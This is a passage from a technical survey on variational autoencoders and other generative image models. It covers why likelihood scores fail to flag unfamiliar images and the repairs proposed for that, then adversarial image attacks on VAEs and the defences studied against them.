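A VAE's likelihood $p(x)$ could also serve as an alarm, one that doesn't depend on the spread of the code or the output. Training raises the likelihood of the training data, so unfamiliar inputs should get a low one. In 1994, Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs and distrusting any new input with a low density. This works well in the linear example with one-number codes, but it failed badly when Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tried it on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018).

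### The test of 2018

Researchers trained models on one set of images, then compared the likelihoods of new images from that set with those of images from another. In the best-known pair, the models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Yoon and colleagues later found that a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error also fails on this pair.

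The test covered PixelCNN, Glow and a VAE. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Glow is a flow, an invertible function that turns an image into a code with as many numbers as the image. Its density for an image is the density of the code, corrected for how much the function stretches space around that image. PixelCNN and Glow give exact likelihoods, but the VAE's likelihood can only be estimated.

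The usual unit of likelihood is bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more probable. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 on new photographs from that dataset but only 2.389 on house numbers. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which makes this a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Glow trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.958 on new clothing and 1.833 on MNIST digits. Glow also gave higher likelihood to house numbers after training on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, or on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs. PixelCNN made the same error on the two pairs that Nalisnick and colleagues tried, clothing against digits and photographs against house numbers.

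The failure occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave photographs a lower likelihood, and one trained on digits correctly gave clothing a lower likelihood. Stopping early would not have helped the model trained on photographs, because it gave house numbers a higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap.

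### The VAE's own results

For the VAE, Nalisnick and colleagues published histograms without averages, which show the unfamiliar images shifted towards higher likelihood on both pairs. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) reported averages from their own VAEs in *Likelihood Regret*. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 4.12 bits on new photographs and 3.63 on house numbers, and one trained on clothing averaged 3.20 on clothing and 2.18 on digits.

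The units of these figures are doubtful, because the same table gives random noise 5.98 bits under the CIFAR-10 VAE, and no model can average less than 8 bits on values drawn evenly from 256 possibilities. The figures may be in nats, which would not change the order of the datasets. The VAE's likelihood had an AUC, which has no units, of 0.193 for house numbers. This means the VAE gave a house number a lower likelihood than a photograph only about 19 per cent of the time. The AUC was 0.008 for MNIST digits and a perfect 1 for noise.

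The VAE's gap between photographs and house numbers was about a third of Glow's in the same comparison. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a VAE's narrow code forces it to ignore some of the detail that the other models describe pixel by pixel. The smaller gap later caused problems for fixes designed for the other models.

### Data with a smaller spread

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the reversal for one type of model. Suppose a model uses a standard normal distribution for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, and its training data have variance 1. The average log-density per number is $-v/2$ plus a constant, where $v$ is the variance of the data being scored. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 0.5 therefore score an average of 0.25 nats higher per number, or 768 nats higher per image.

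For a general model, they approximated the log-density around the shared mean $x_0$ of the two datasets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ln p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\!\big[\nabla^2 \ln p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big].$$

Here $p^*$ is the distribution of the training data, $q$ is the distribution of the unfamiliar data, and the two $\Sigma$s are their covariances. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the log-density curves downwards at $x_0$, less varied data get a higher likelihood.

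They could work out the curvature for a constant-volume flow, a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every image. With the measured variances of the two datasets, the difference becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the codes' distribution and the three $\alpha$s, one for each colour, depend on the network's weights. Squares cannot be negative, so no setting of the weights makes the predicted gap favour the photographs. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As the formula predicts, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

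The result applies only to constant-volume flows, and it relies on a local approximation and on the datasets having nearly equal means. It does not cover ordinary Glow, which stretches space differently around different images, or VAEs, which are not invertible functions. The reversal has been measured in VAEs, but this derivation does not explain it.

### High density without typicality

The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number, although it gave house numbers a higher likelihood. In high dimensions there is no contradiction. For a standard normal distribution with $d$ dimensions,

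$$\ln p(x) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

With $d = 1{,}000$, the squared length of a sample averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 45. The log-density is therefore about 500 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie about 31.6 from the origin, and the chance of one landing within 20 of it is below $10^{-68}$.

Samples concentrate near radius 31.6 because there is much more volume there. A ball of that radius has $2^{1000}$, or about $e^{693}$, times the volume of a ball with half the radius. Density falls by a factor of only $e^{375}$ between radius 15.8 and radius 31.6, so the extra volume outweighs the drop in density. The region where samples concentrate is called the typical set.

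Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. Their test takes $M$ new inputs and computes

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\ln p(x_m) - H\right|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over the training data. If the result is larger than nearly all the values obtained from batches of held-out familiar data, the test rejects the whole batch. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases of 2018, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between model types.

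Batches matter because the likelihood of a single sample is noisy. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so a shift of 10 nats is too small to detect in one sample. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to about 2.2 nats, but a user testing one image has no similar images to average. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied the test to single images with a diffusion model and reported significant gains.

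A likelihood in the normal range is also weak evidence that an input is familiar. The point (31.6, 0, 0, ..., 0) would pass the test because it has the log-density of a typical sample, even though its first number is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean.

Other evidence also suggests that typicality is not the full explanation. Glow should place the codes of its training photographs about 55.4 from the origin. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) found that Glow mapped photographs, faces and house numbers to shells with average radii between 42 and 54, so the training data were not in the model's typical set either. The paper also scored each image by averaging its log-likelihood across several models and subtracting the variance between them. This score detected house numbers better than a code's distance from the origin did, although in theory it should not have been able to detect typicality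 at all.

### Background pixels and simple images

Another explanation is that background pixels dominate an image's likelihood, as Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In a PixelCNN++ model trained on clothing, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.85. Digits have more black background than clothes, so they score higher regardless of their shape.

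Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, emphasised simplicity. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until only one colour remained, the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation stronger than −0.9 across datasets. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects diffusion models too.

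The background and simplicity explanations overlap with typicality. For example, a uniformly grey image is simple, has the high density of an unusually central point, and almost never comes up as a sample. But the repair for typicality is a two-sided threshold on the likelihood, while the repair for the other two is to subtract the part of the likelihood that comes from background or simplicity.

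*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) helps explain the subtraction. It proves that likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space. Random noise, which likelihood detects perfectly, fits that assumption, but house numbers do not. If their density $q(x)$ were known, the best score would be the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. Since it is unknown, a repair needs a substitute for $q$.

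Ren and colleagues used a second model as the substitute. They replaced randomly chosen pixels in the training images, usually 10 to 20 per cent of them, to destroy the objects but keep the background statistics. They trained the second model on the damaged images and scored each input by

$$\ln p(x) - \ln p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

With PixelCNN++, the AUC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing and from 0.095 to 0.931 for house numbers against photographs. The amount of damage was chosen using a different set of unfamiliar images. On DNA sequences from newly discovered bacteria, the AUC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755.

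Serrà and colleagues instead used a general-purpose image compressor, which needs no training. Their score is $-\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$, where $L(x)$ is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. With Glow, this score raised the AUC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

Neither repair carries over reliably to VAEs. Xiao and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.265 for house numbers with the background ratio. They suggest that the narrow code smooths out the pixel-level contrast that the ratio depends on. The compression score reached 0.912 for house numbers but 0.032 for random noise, which the VAE's likelihood alone had detected perfectly. Noise hardly compresses, so the large file size being subtracted outweighed the relatively small gap in the VAE's likelihood.

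### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed a score for VAEs that uses the encoder. For each new input, they keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder's distribution over codes until the ELBO for that one input stops rising. The increase is the likelihood regret:

$$\text{regret}(x) = \text{ELBO}(x;\, q_{\text{best}}) - \text{ELBO}(x;\, q_{\text{encoder}}).$$

In the earlier example with codes A and B, an encoder that gave them equal probability had an ELBO of −3.22, against a best possible value of −3.00, so the regret is 0.22 nats. The encoder was trained on images like those in the training data, so its initial output for such images should be close to the best one. The regret should be larger for unfamiliar images.

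The AUC for house numbers rose from 0.193 to 0.875, and for digits against clothing from 0.201 to 0.988. It was only 0.714 for faces and 0.691 for LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes. Xiao and colleagues attribute these lower scores to textures much like those in CIFAR-10. Changing the KL weight $\beta$ between 0.1 and 10 made little difference. Adjusting the decoder as well reduced the AUC for house numbers to 0.195, because an adjustable decoder can fit any single image.

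Regret measures how badly the encoder extrapolates, which is only indirectly related to how unfamiliar an input is. In the linear example, a trained encoder can give the exact posterior for every input, so regret is zero at $x = 100$ as well as at $x = 1$. Improving the encoder could therefore stop regret from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, proposed a faster score called ROSE. It estimates how much the model's weights would change if the new image were added to the training set. They compared ROSE with the earlier fixes on one VAE trained on CIFAR-10, and the table shows the AUCs.

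| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Compression (PNG) | Regret | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.907 |
| Faces | 0.428 | 0.333 | 0.588 | 0.682 | 0.778 |
| Scenes | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.660 | 0.513 | 0.526 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.172 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Uniform colour | 0.277 | 0.223 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.973 |

Neither Regret nor ROSE fails disastrously here, but both barely beat guessing on scenes. Regret processed about 2.5 images a second and ROSE about 110. Choi and colleagues also changed the brightness of the face photographs. As brightness rose from a fifth of normal to almost double, the background ratio's AUC rose from 0.010 to 0.870, while ROSE's stayed between 0.774 and 0.976. A good result for the background ratio on one dataset may therefore depend on an incidental property such as exposure.

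### Giving more weight to higher-level codes

A hierarchical VAE has several levels of code. The lowest level holds many numbers and describes details such as edges, while higher levels hold fewer numbers and describe more of the content. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues argue in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) that low-level features learned from one dataset also describe other datasets well, and that these features dominate the likelihood because they involve so many numbers. To check this, they trained one model on images of clothing and another on images of digits. The two encoders' features were strongly correlated in early layers and less so in later ones.

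Their score compares two versions of the ELBO. The ordinary version, $\mathcal{L}$, uses the encoder's codes at every level. The other, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, keeps the encoder's codes only above level $k$ and draws the lower ones from the model's own predictions, given the higher ones. The score is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

A model trained on clothing reconstructs a digit well from all its codes, but from the higher codes alone it produces something closer to clothing. $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ therefore drops sharply, and the score is high.

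In a ten-level model trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary likelihood averaged 3.46 bits on photographs and 2.35 on house numbers, so house numbers got the higher likelihood, as usual. When the two lowest levels were drawn from the model's predictions, the averages rose to 19.7 and 25.1. The increase was larger for house numbers, at about 22.8 bits against 16.2 for photographs, so it ranks the two sets correctly. Using this increase to separate them gave an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.811 for a simpler four-level model. For digits against clothing, using the increase instead of the ordinary likelihood raised a three-level model's AUC from 0.268 to 0.964.

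These results are somewhat optimistic, because Havtorn and colleagues reported the value of $k$ that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset. In practice, they propose choosing $k$ by looking for the level where an input departs most from familiar data. They also expect the score to fail if unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data only in low-level details, such as an unusual kind of noise.

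### The mismatch within the house-number dataset

The official training and test sets of house numbers don't match. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) compared random parts of the two sets by FID, a distance between image statistics. The distance was 3.3 between two parts of the training set, but 16.7 between a part of the training set and a part of the test set. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. The SVHN test images seem to cover only part of the range of the training images and to include a larger share of easy ones. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on the official training set both gave the test images a higher likelihood than the training images. The mismatch hardly affected classifiers, which may be why nobody had noticed it. Mixing the two sets and splitting them again removed it.

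This mismatch undermines likelihood tests of models trained on SVHN, because unusually easy test images make such a model look better than it is. It may also have enlarged the gap that Nalisnick and colleagues reported, since they scored the official test images. It does not undermine the reversal itself, because it cannot affect the training of a model that uses only CIFAR-10. The reversal also appears without house numbers, as when models trained on images of clothing give handwritten digits higher likelihood. Not all researchers have switched to the new split, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still uses the official one.

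### Likelihood alarms in 2025 and 2026

The reversal is still easy to reproduce. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found it again with Glow and notes that it is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. It may be mostly a problem of images, since the title of a 2026 paper asks *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*

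Better generative models have not solved this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared flows of several sizes trained on faces and found no strong link between how well they modelled faces and how well they detected CIFAR-10 photographs. It also reports that a modern diffusion model can fail catastrophically at the task.

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted a diffusion model to the features that a pre-trained encoder extracts from images, rather than to their pixels. Likelihood then detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the best other methods. They conclude that likelihood is not inherently flawed as a score and that the problem comes from properties of pixel space. But the encoder's training has already shaped which information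 the features emphasize, so the density model no longer has to separate content from background by itself.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) leaves the flow unchanged and disturbs each input before scoring it. The less an input resembles a stored set of familiar examples, the more strongly it is disturbed. This restores the expected order of likelihoods. The order stays correct even if the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with the stored examples.

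Another way to try to detect unfamiliar images with a VAE is to use the probability of the code under the prior. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) compared code likelihoods for MNIST digits and unfamiliar images in ordinary VAEs and found so much overlap that detection was almost impossible. Prior holes are one reason to expect this overlap.

*Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)* (Alessi, Ansuini and Rodríguez, 2025) trains the prior probability of a code to follow the density of the data. It uses PCA to reduce each training image to as many numbers as the code has, then estimates the density $\rho_i$ around each image from its neighbours. It adds a penalty to the VAE's loss that grows with the gap between $\rho_i$ and the log-prior probability of the image's code, with more weight where the density estimate is more certain. If the prior is adjustable, the penalty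 also moves it towards dense regions. A second version of the penalty corrects for how densities change when codes are relabelled.

On MNIST, the simpler penalty brought the two sets of log-densities much closer. With one adjustable prior, the Wasserstein distance between them fell from 7.46 to 0.35. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. Alessi and colleagues trained on digits and tested on clothing. With a standard normal prior and no penalty, the codes of clothing were on average 0.50 nats more probable than those of digits. The simpler penalty cut this difference to 0.02, which still would not flag clothing as unfamiliar. With a mixture of bell curves as the prior, clothing was already 2.8 nats less probable than digits, and the penalty widened the gap to 3.6. With the other adjustable prior, the penalty narrowed the gap from 3.1 to 2.8. The version with the correction made clothing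 more probable than digits under all three priors.

They acknowledge that they tested only simple datasets and small networks. Training on digits and testing on clothing is also the easy direction. Even without the penalty, the ELBO was more than 1,000 nats lower for clothing than for digits, so ordinary likelihood was already enough to flag the clothing. The experiments do not include the cases where likelihood fails, such as a VAE trained on clothing and tested on digits, or one trained on photographs and tested on house numbers.

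## Small image changes that alter a variational autoencoder's output

Researchers can test a VAE's fragility directly by taking a familiar image and searching for a small change that makes the VAE reconstruct something else. They call this an adversarial attack.

### Moving a code towards another image's code

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, developed one of the first attacks on VAEs. They picked an original image $x$ and a target image $x_t$, then searched for a distortion $d$ that minimises

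$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x+d)\,\|\,q(z \mid x_t)\big) + C\,\lVert d\rVert.$$

The first term moves the encoder's distribution towards that of the target, and the second keeps the change small. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. The decoder receives only the code, so if the two distributions match, it reconstructs the target. When Tabacof and colleagues targeted the output instead of the code, they only managed to blur the reconstruction.

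Suppose again that one number in the code changes by 0.1 per unit change in each of 784 pixels, rising with some and falling with others, and that the target's code is 2 away. A distortion of length $t$ can move the code by at most $2.8t$. If the squared gap replaces the KL divergence, the search minimises $(2-2.8t)^2 + Ct$. It closes half the gap when $C$ is 5.6 and 91 per cent when $C$ is 1. Closing the whole gap takes a distortion of length 0.71, or about 0.026 per pixel.

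*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how an attacker could exploit a VAE's sensitivity to small image changes. In its example, two people save bandwidth by sharing a VAE and sending each other only codes. The attacker gives the sender a slightly distorted picture of a kitten. The sender encodes it, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into a request for money.

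Kos and colleagues attacked VAEs and a variant called the VAE-GAN, which trains the decoder against a second network that judges whether images look real. For the VAE-GAN on MNIST, altering a digit so that its code matched that of a 0 took an average distortion of length 2.96, or about 0.11 per pixel. Almost every altered digit was reconstructed as a 0, while random noise of the same size had no significant effect on the reconstructions. On house numbers, about 85 of 100 altered images were reconstructed as convincing zeros. But of 12 altered images examined more closely, two already looked like zeros to a person before reconstruction.

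The VAE's code uncertainty does not reveal a successful attack. The search by Tabacof and colleagues matches the target's spreads as well as its centres, so the encoder assigns the altered image as much uncertainty as a genuine picture of the target. The reconstruction error would be large if a 7 came back as a 0, but computing it requires the input. In the kitten example, the sender could decode the code and compare the result with the input, but the receiver doesn't have the input.

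### Plain and variational autoencoders compared

Tabacof and colleagues ran the same test on plain autoencoders, using 25 pairs of images each from MNIST and a dataset of house numbers. They measured how much distortion was needed to make the output essentially match the target. VAEs appeared only "slightly more resistant" than plain autoencoders. The dataset mattered far more, since both designs were much harder to fool on MNIST than on house numbers.

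Both kinds of autoencoder were much harder to fool than classifiers. Distortions large enough to change a classifier's label left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and moving a reconstruction closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. Classifiers' internal scores also changed roughly in proportion to the distortion. Their labels changed suddenly because of the last step, which turns those scores into probabilities.

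Using random codes after training does not protect a VAE either. Kos and colleagues ran their main experiments with the centre of each code distribution, then repeated some with random draws. The outputs changed little, and the attacks generally still worked.

Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, attacked the code itself, as someone tampering with a transmission might. They compared VAEs with deterministic versions that used the same networks and the same penalty for codes that departed from a normal distribution. The deterministic versions were slightly more robust. In one pair, the deterministic model scored 0.203 and the VAE 0.183 on MNIST, and 0.225 and 0.224 on faces, using a measure of image similarity where higher is better. This is surprising, because the noise in a VAE's codes should smooth its decoder. The penalty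 means the deterministic models were not plain autoencoders, but the result suggests that a VAE's random codes are not what makes its decoder stable.

### Sensitive encoders and gaps between codes

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, argue that the problem arises because a small change in the image can greatly change the code, and a small change in the code can greatly change the output. Both effects are worse when the codes have almost no noise, because powerful networks can then use the codes like entries in a lookup table, with untrained gaps between them.

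Targeted attacks, however, succeed because the encoder is too sensitive to changes that were absent from its training, not because of gaps. These attacks move the code to where the encoder puts a real image, a region the decoder has been trained to handle well. In the two-value example, a tiny change across zero can flip the output even though the decoder handles both codes well. Gaps matter more for untargeted attacks, which try to do as much damage as possible without aiming for a particular image. A defence that only fills gaps would leave targeted attacks possible.

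### Measuring resistance

An attack on an autoencoder can partly succeed, unlike an attack on a classifier, which succeeds when the label changes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) therefore repeated each attack with 51 values of $C$. They plotted the output's distance from the target against the size of the distortion, scaled both axes to run from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the curve. An area near 100 per cent means the attacks barely worked.

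A simple VAE averaged 25 per cent over three datasets against attacks on the code and 27 against attacks on the output. The best version of DRAW, a VAE that builds up its image in steps, scored 95 against attacks on the code but only 47 against attacks on the output. The lower figure is more relevant because an attacker can choose the method, though it may still overstate DRAW's resistance if a better search exists.

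Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, measure the encoder's local stretching of space without running a search. If $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the encoder's centres and spreads, the matrix

$$G = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

gives the average squared distance $d^\top G\,d$ that a small change $d$ moves the code. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ is the greatest stretch in any direction, and its eigenvector is the direction that produces it. In the 784-pixel example, the largest eigenvalue is $2.8^2 = 7.84$. The contractive penalty, by contrast, adds up the stretch over all directions.

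A single step in the worst direction ruined reconstructions of digits, clothing and faces, although the altered inputs looked almost the same as the originals. Khan and Storkey propose a second score, the entropy of the eigenvalues, which they expect to be low when the encoder stretches all directions equally. But for eigenvalues that add up to one, entropy is highest when they are equal, so the largest eigenvalue is easier to interpret.

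### A larger beta

Khan and Storkey trained VAEs with 50 values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 10, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. As $\beta$ rose, the largest eigenvalue fell, and damaging the output took a larger step in the worst direction. They conclude that a larger $\beta$ makes the latent space smoother.

A lower eigenvalue can also mean that the code contains less information. In the linear example with a data variance of 1 and a decoder variance of 0.2, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 cuts the encoder's slope from 0.89 to 0.45. The eigenvalue drops from 0.8 to 0.2, but the distances between the codes of different inputs halve too, so a small change to an input still moves its code just as far relative to those distances. The reconstruction also keeps less of the input.

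Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar discrepancy in real networks. They attacked VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, using 500 pairs of original and target images and a fixed limit on the distortion. The attacks moved the codes less as $\beta$ rose, but even at large $\beta$, the reconstructions of the altered images resembled the target more than the original.

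Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 also worsened the model's fit to test images, increasing $-\ln p(x)$ from 233.9 to 250.6 nats. The KL term on those images fell from 15.1 to 3.9, so the code carried much less information. The evidence from Khan and Storkey is mostly about the encoder and about steps in fixed directions. The test by Kuzina and colleagues is more relevant to someone who needs a correct output, and it suggests that raising $\beta$ is a weak defence.

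### Penalising dependence between code numbers

Willetts and colleagues wanted the overlap between code distributions that a larger $\beta$ produces, but with less loss of quality. They put the extra weight on only one part of the KL term, the total correlation:

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

The penalty is zero when the numbers in the code are independent of one another across the whole dataset. Other researchers had introduced it to make each number describe a separate feature, such as size or rotation. Willetts and colleagues found that the penalty made VAEs harder to attack, but generally not by making the features more separate.

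In one test, they altered a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman so that a VAE would reconstruct it as the magazine editor Anna Wintour. An ordinary VAE produced an image much like Wintour. The VAE with the penalty did not, but its output was a poor likeness of Jackman too. The defence would count as a success if judged only by how close the output came to the target, even though the altered input had spoiled the reconstruction.

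To improve the reconstructions, Willetts and colleagues combined the penalty with a hierarchical VAE. They first tried a chain of levels in which only the lowest fed the decoder, and the penalty gave no improvement. They suspected that an attacker could control the output through that one level. Their final design, the Seatbelt-VAE, feeds every level to the decoder, so an attack has to change them all. With this model, the reconstruction of the altered photograph still looked like Jackman.

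They also trained classifiers on the codes and attacked the encoder. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | VAE | 72 | 15 |
| House numbers | With penalty, one level | 69 | 46 |
| House numbers | Seatbelt-VAE | 78 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 57 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | With penalty, one level | 49 | 26 |
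| CIFAR-10 | Seatbelt-VAE | 48 | 39 |

On house numbers, the Seatbelt-VAE was more accurate than the ordinary VAE both before and after the attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 23 points more accurate under attack but 9 points less accurate on unaltered images.

Willetts and colleagues report another gain for the Seatbelt-VAE, on pictures of chairs and 3D faces. At the largest penalty weights, the negative log-likelihood of the target image, which measures an attack's effect on the output, only doubled. The KL divergence that remained after an attack grew about ten-million-fold, but this number depends heavily on the spreads of the codes. Two bell curves whose centres are 1 apart have a divergence of 2 if both spreads are 0.5, and 200 if both are 0.05.

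The penalty can also make the decoder more fragile. When Lu and Chen attacked codes directly, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 50 lowered the robustness score from 0.084 to 0.074. The best weight might therefore depend on whether the main concern is altered images or altered codes.

Several levels of code do not protect a VAE by themselves. Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a large hierarchical VAE trained on celebrity faces, by altering photographs so that their codes matched a target image's at only the highest levels. When the attack matched two levels, the altered photographs scored 0.97 against the originals on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. Their reconstructions scored 0.65 against the target's reconstruction and 0.25 against the original's. The reconstructions copied features of the target such as hairstyle, smile and the direction of the face. NVAE does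 not use the Seatbelt-VAE's total correlation penalty, so this result is not evidence against that model.

However, Kuzina and colleagues found that NVAE's likelihood scores were lower for altered photographs than for real ones. They used the version of the ELBO that takes only the higher-level codes from the encoder, and the difference held at every cut-off they tried. A model's likelihood score can therefore signal a problem even when its output is wrong. The test used only 45 altered images, and the attack did not try to keep the likelihood normal.

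### Mixed images and re-encoded outputs

Khan and Storkey's own defence fills the gaps between codes with mixtures of training examples. It blends two images and their codes in the same proportion,

$$x_m = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j, \qquad z_m = \alpha z_i + (1-\alpha)z_j,$$

and adds a penalty if the encoder does not map $x_m$ to $z_m$ or the decoder does not map $z_m$ to $x_m$. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this lowered the largest eigenvalue without much loss of reconstruction quality. Khan and Storkey caution that some gaps may remain, and that they tested only untargeted attacks.

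This training changes the decoder's output in a gap, but not necessarily into something meaningful. Halfway between a 3 and an 8, the decoder learns to output one digit on top of the other. The output then changes gradually instead of jumping, which makes it less fragile. But the network also learns to reconstruct such blends accurately, so reconstruction error becomes less useful for flagging them.

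Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, started from a different fault, which is that a VAE does not reliably recover a code after decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. In the two-value example, a code of 0.5 decodes to almost exactly 1, which the encoder maps back to 0.98. They trained the encoder to be consistent with the decoder on images that the VAE generates. This gives the encoder training inputs beyond the original data, and the method can also repair an already trained VAE without access to that data.

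Their encoders were less sensitive to adversarial changes. But an encoder that is consistent on generated images may still be unstable on altered ones.

### A guaranteed radius of stability

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, note that later attacks have broken many classifier defences that had been tested but not proven to work. They therefore designed a VAE with a proven limit on how far a small change to the input can move its output. They do this by limiting each network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. To keep the constant of a three-layer network to at most 5, it is enough to limit each layer's constant to $5^{1/3}$, or about 1.71.

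Because a VAE's codes are random, two reconstructions of the same image can differ, so the guarantee has to be about probability. Barrett and colleagues call a VAE $(r, \epsilon)$-robust to a change if the reconstruction moves by at most $r$ with a probability greater than $\epsilon$. Let $a$ be the decoder's constant, $b$ the constant for the encoder's centres, and $\sigma$ a fixed list of code spreads. One of their two bounds guarantees this for every change smaller than

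$$R = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}.$$

With settings from the MNIST experiments, $r = 8$, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $a = b = 5$ and $\lVert\sigma\rVert = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.22. Doubling both Lipschitz constants reduces it to 0.05.

This guarantee is weak in practice. A distance of 8 is equivalent to turning 64 pixels from black to white, which can change one digit into another, and the guarantee allows even larger changes up to half the time. A radius of 0.22 is about one-thirteenth of the average distortion in the MNIST attack by Kos and colleagues.

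When Barrett and colleagues attacked the networks, the measured radius was always larger than the guaranteed one, often by a wide margin. It was also larger on average than for a standard VAE. Constants between roughly 5 and 10 were useful. Smaller ones made the reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the VAE about as fragile as a standard one. Within the useful range, smaller constants gave more stability but worse reconstructions.

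### Searches that stop too early

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that existing attacks can make autoencoders look more robust than they are. Some layers shrink changes in certain directions almost to nothing. The gradient that guides an attack's search also shrinks as it passes back through these layers, so the search can stop before it finds the most damaging change to the image. Saturated units in a contractive encoder can cause the same problem.

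The two-value example has such a decoder, $g(z) = \tanh(24.5z)$. At a code of 0.98 its slope is practically zero, so a search guided by the output's gradient has no useful direction to follow. Yet moving the code to −0.98 would change the output from 1 to −1.

Their attack, called GRILL, maximises

$$\delta^{*}\sum_k \delta_k,$$

where $\delta^{*}$ is the change in the output and $\delta_k$ is the change after layer $k$. If the gradient of $\delta^{*}$ vanishes, the gradients from the earlier layers can still guide the search. Because the two parts are multiplied, the damage to the output still determines how much weight those gradients get. GRILL did more damage than existing attacks across several designs, and the tests included a β-VAE, a VAE with the total correlation penalty and NVAE.

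The robustness scores from earlier attacks are therefore best read as upper limits. This applies to the gains from a larger $\beta$ and from the Seatbelt-VAE, but not to the radius that Barrett and colleagues proved, which does not depend on a search for attacks.

### The encoders of image generators

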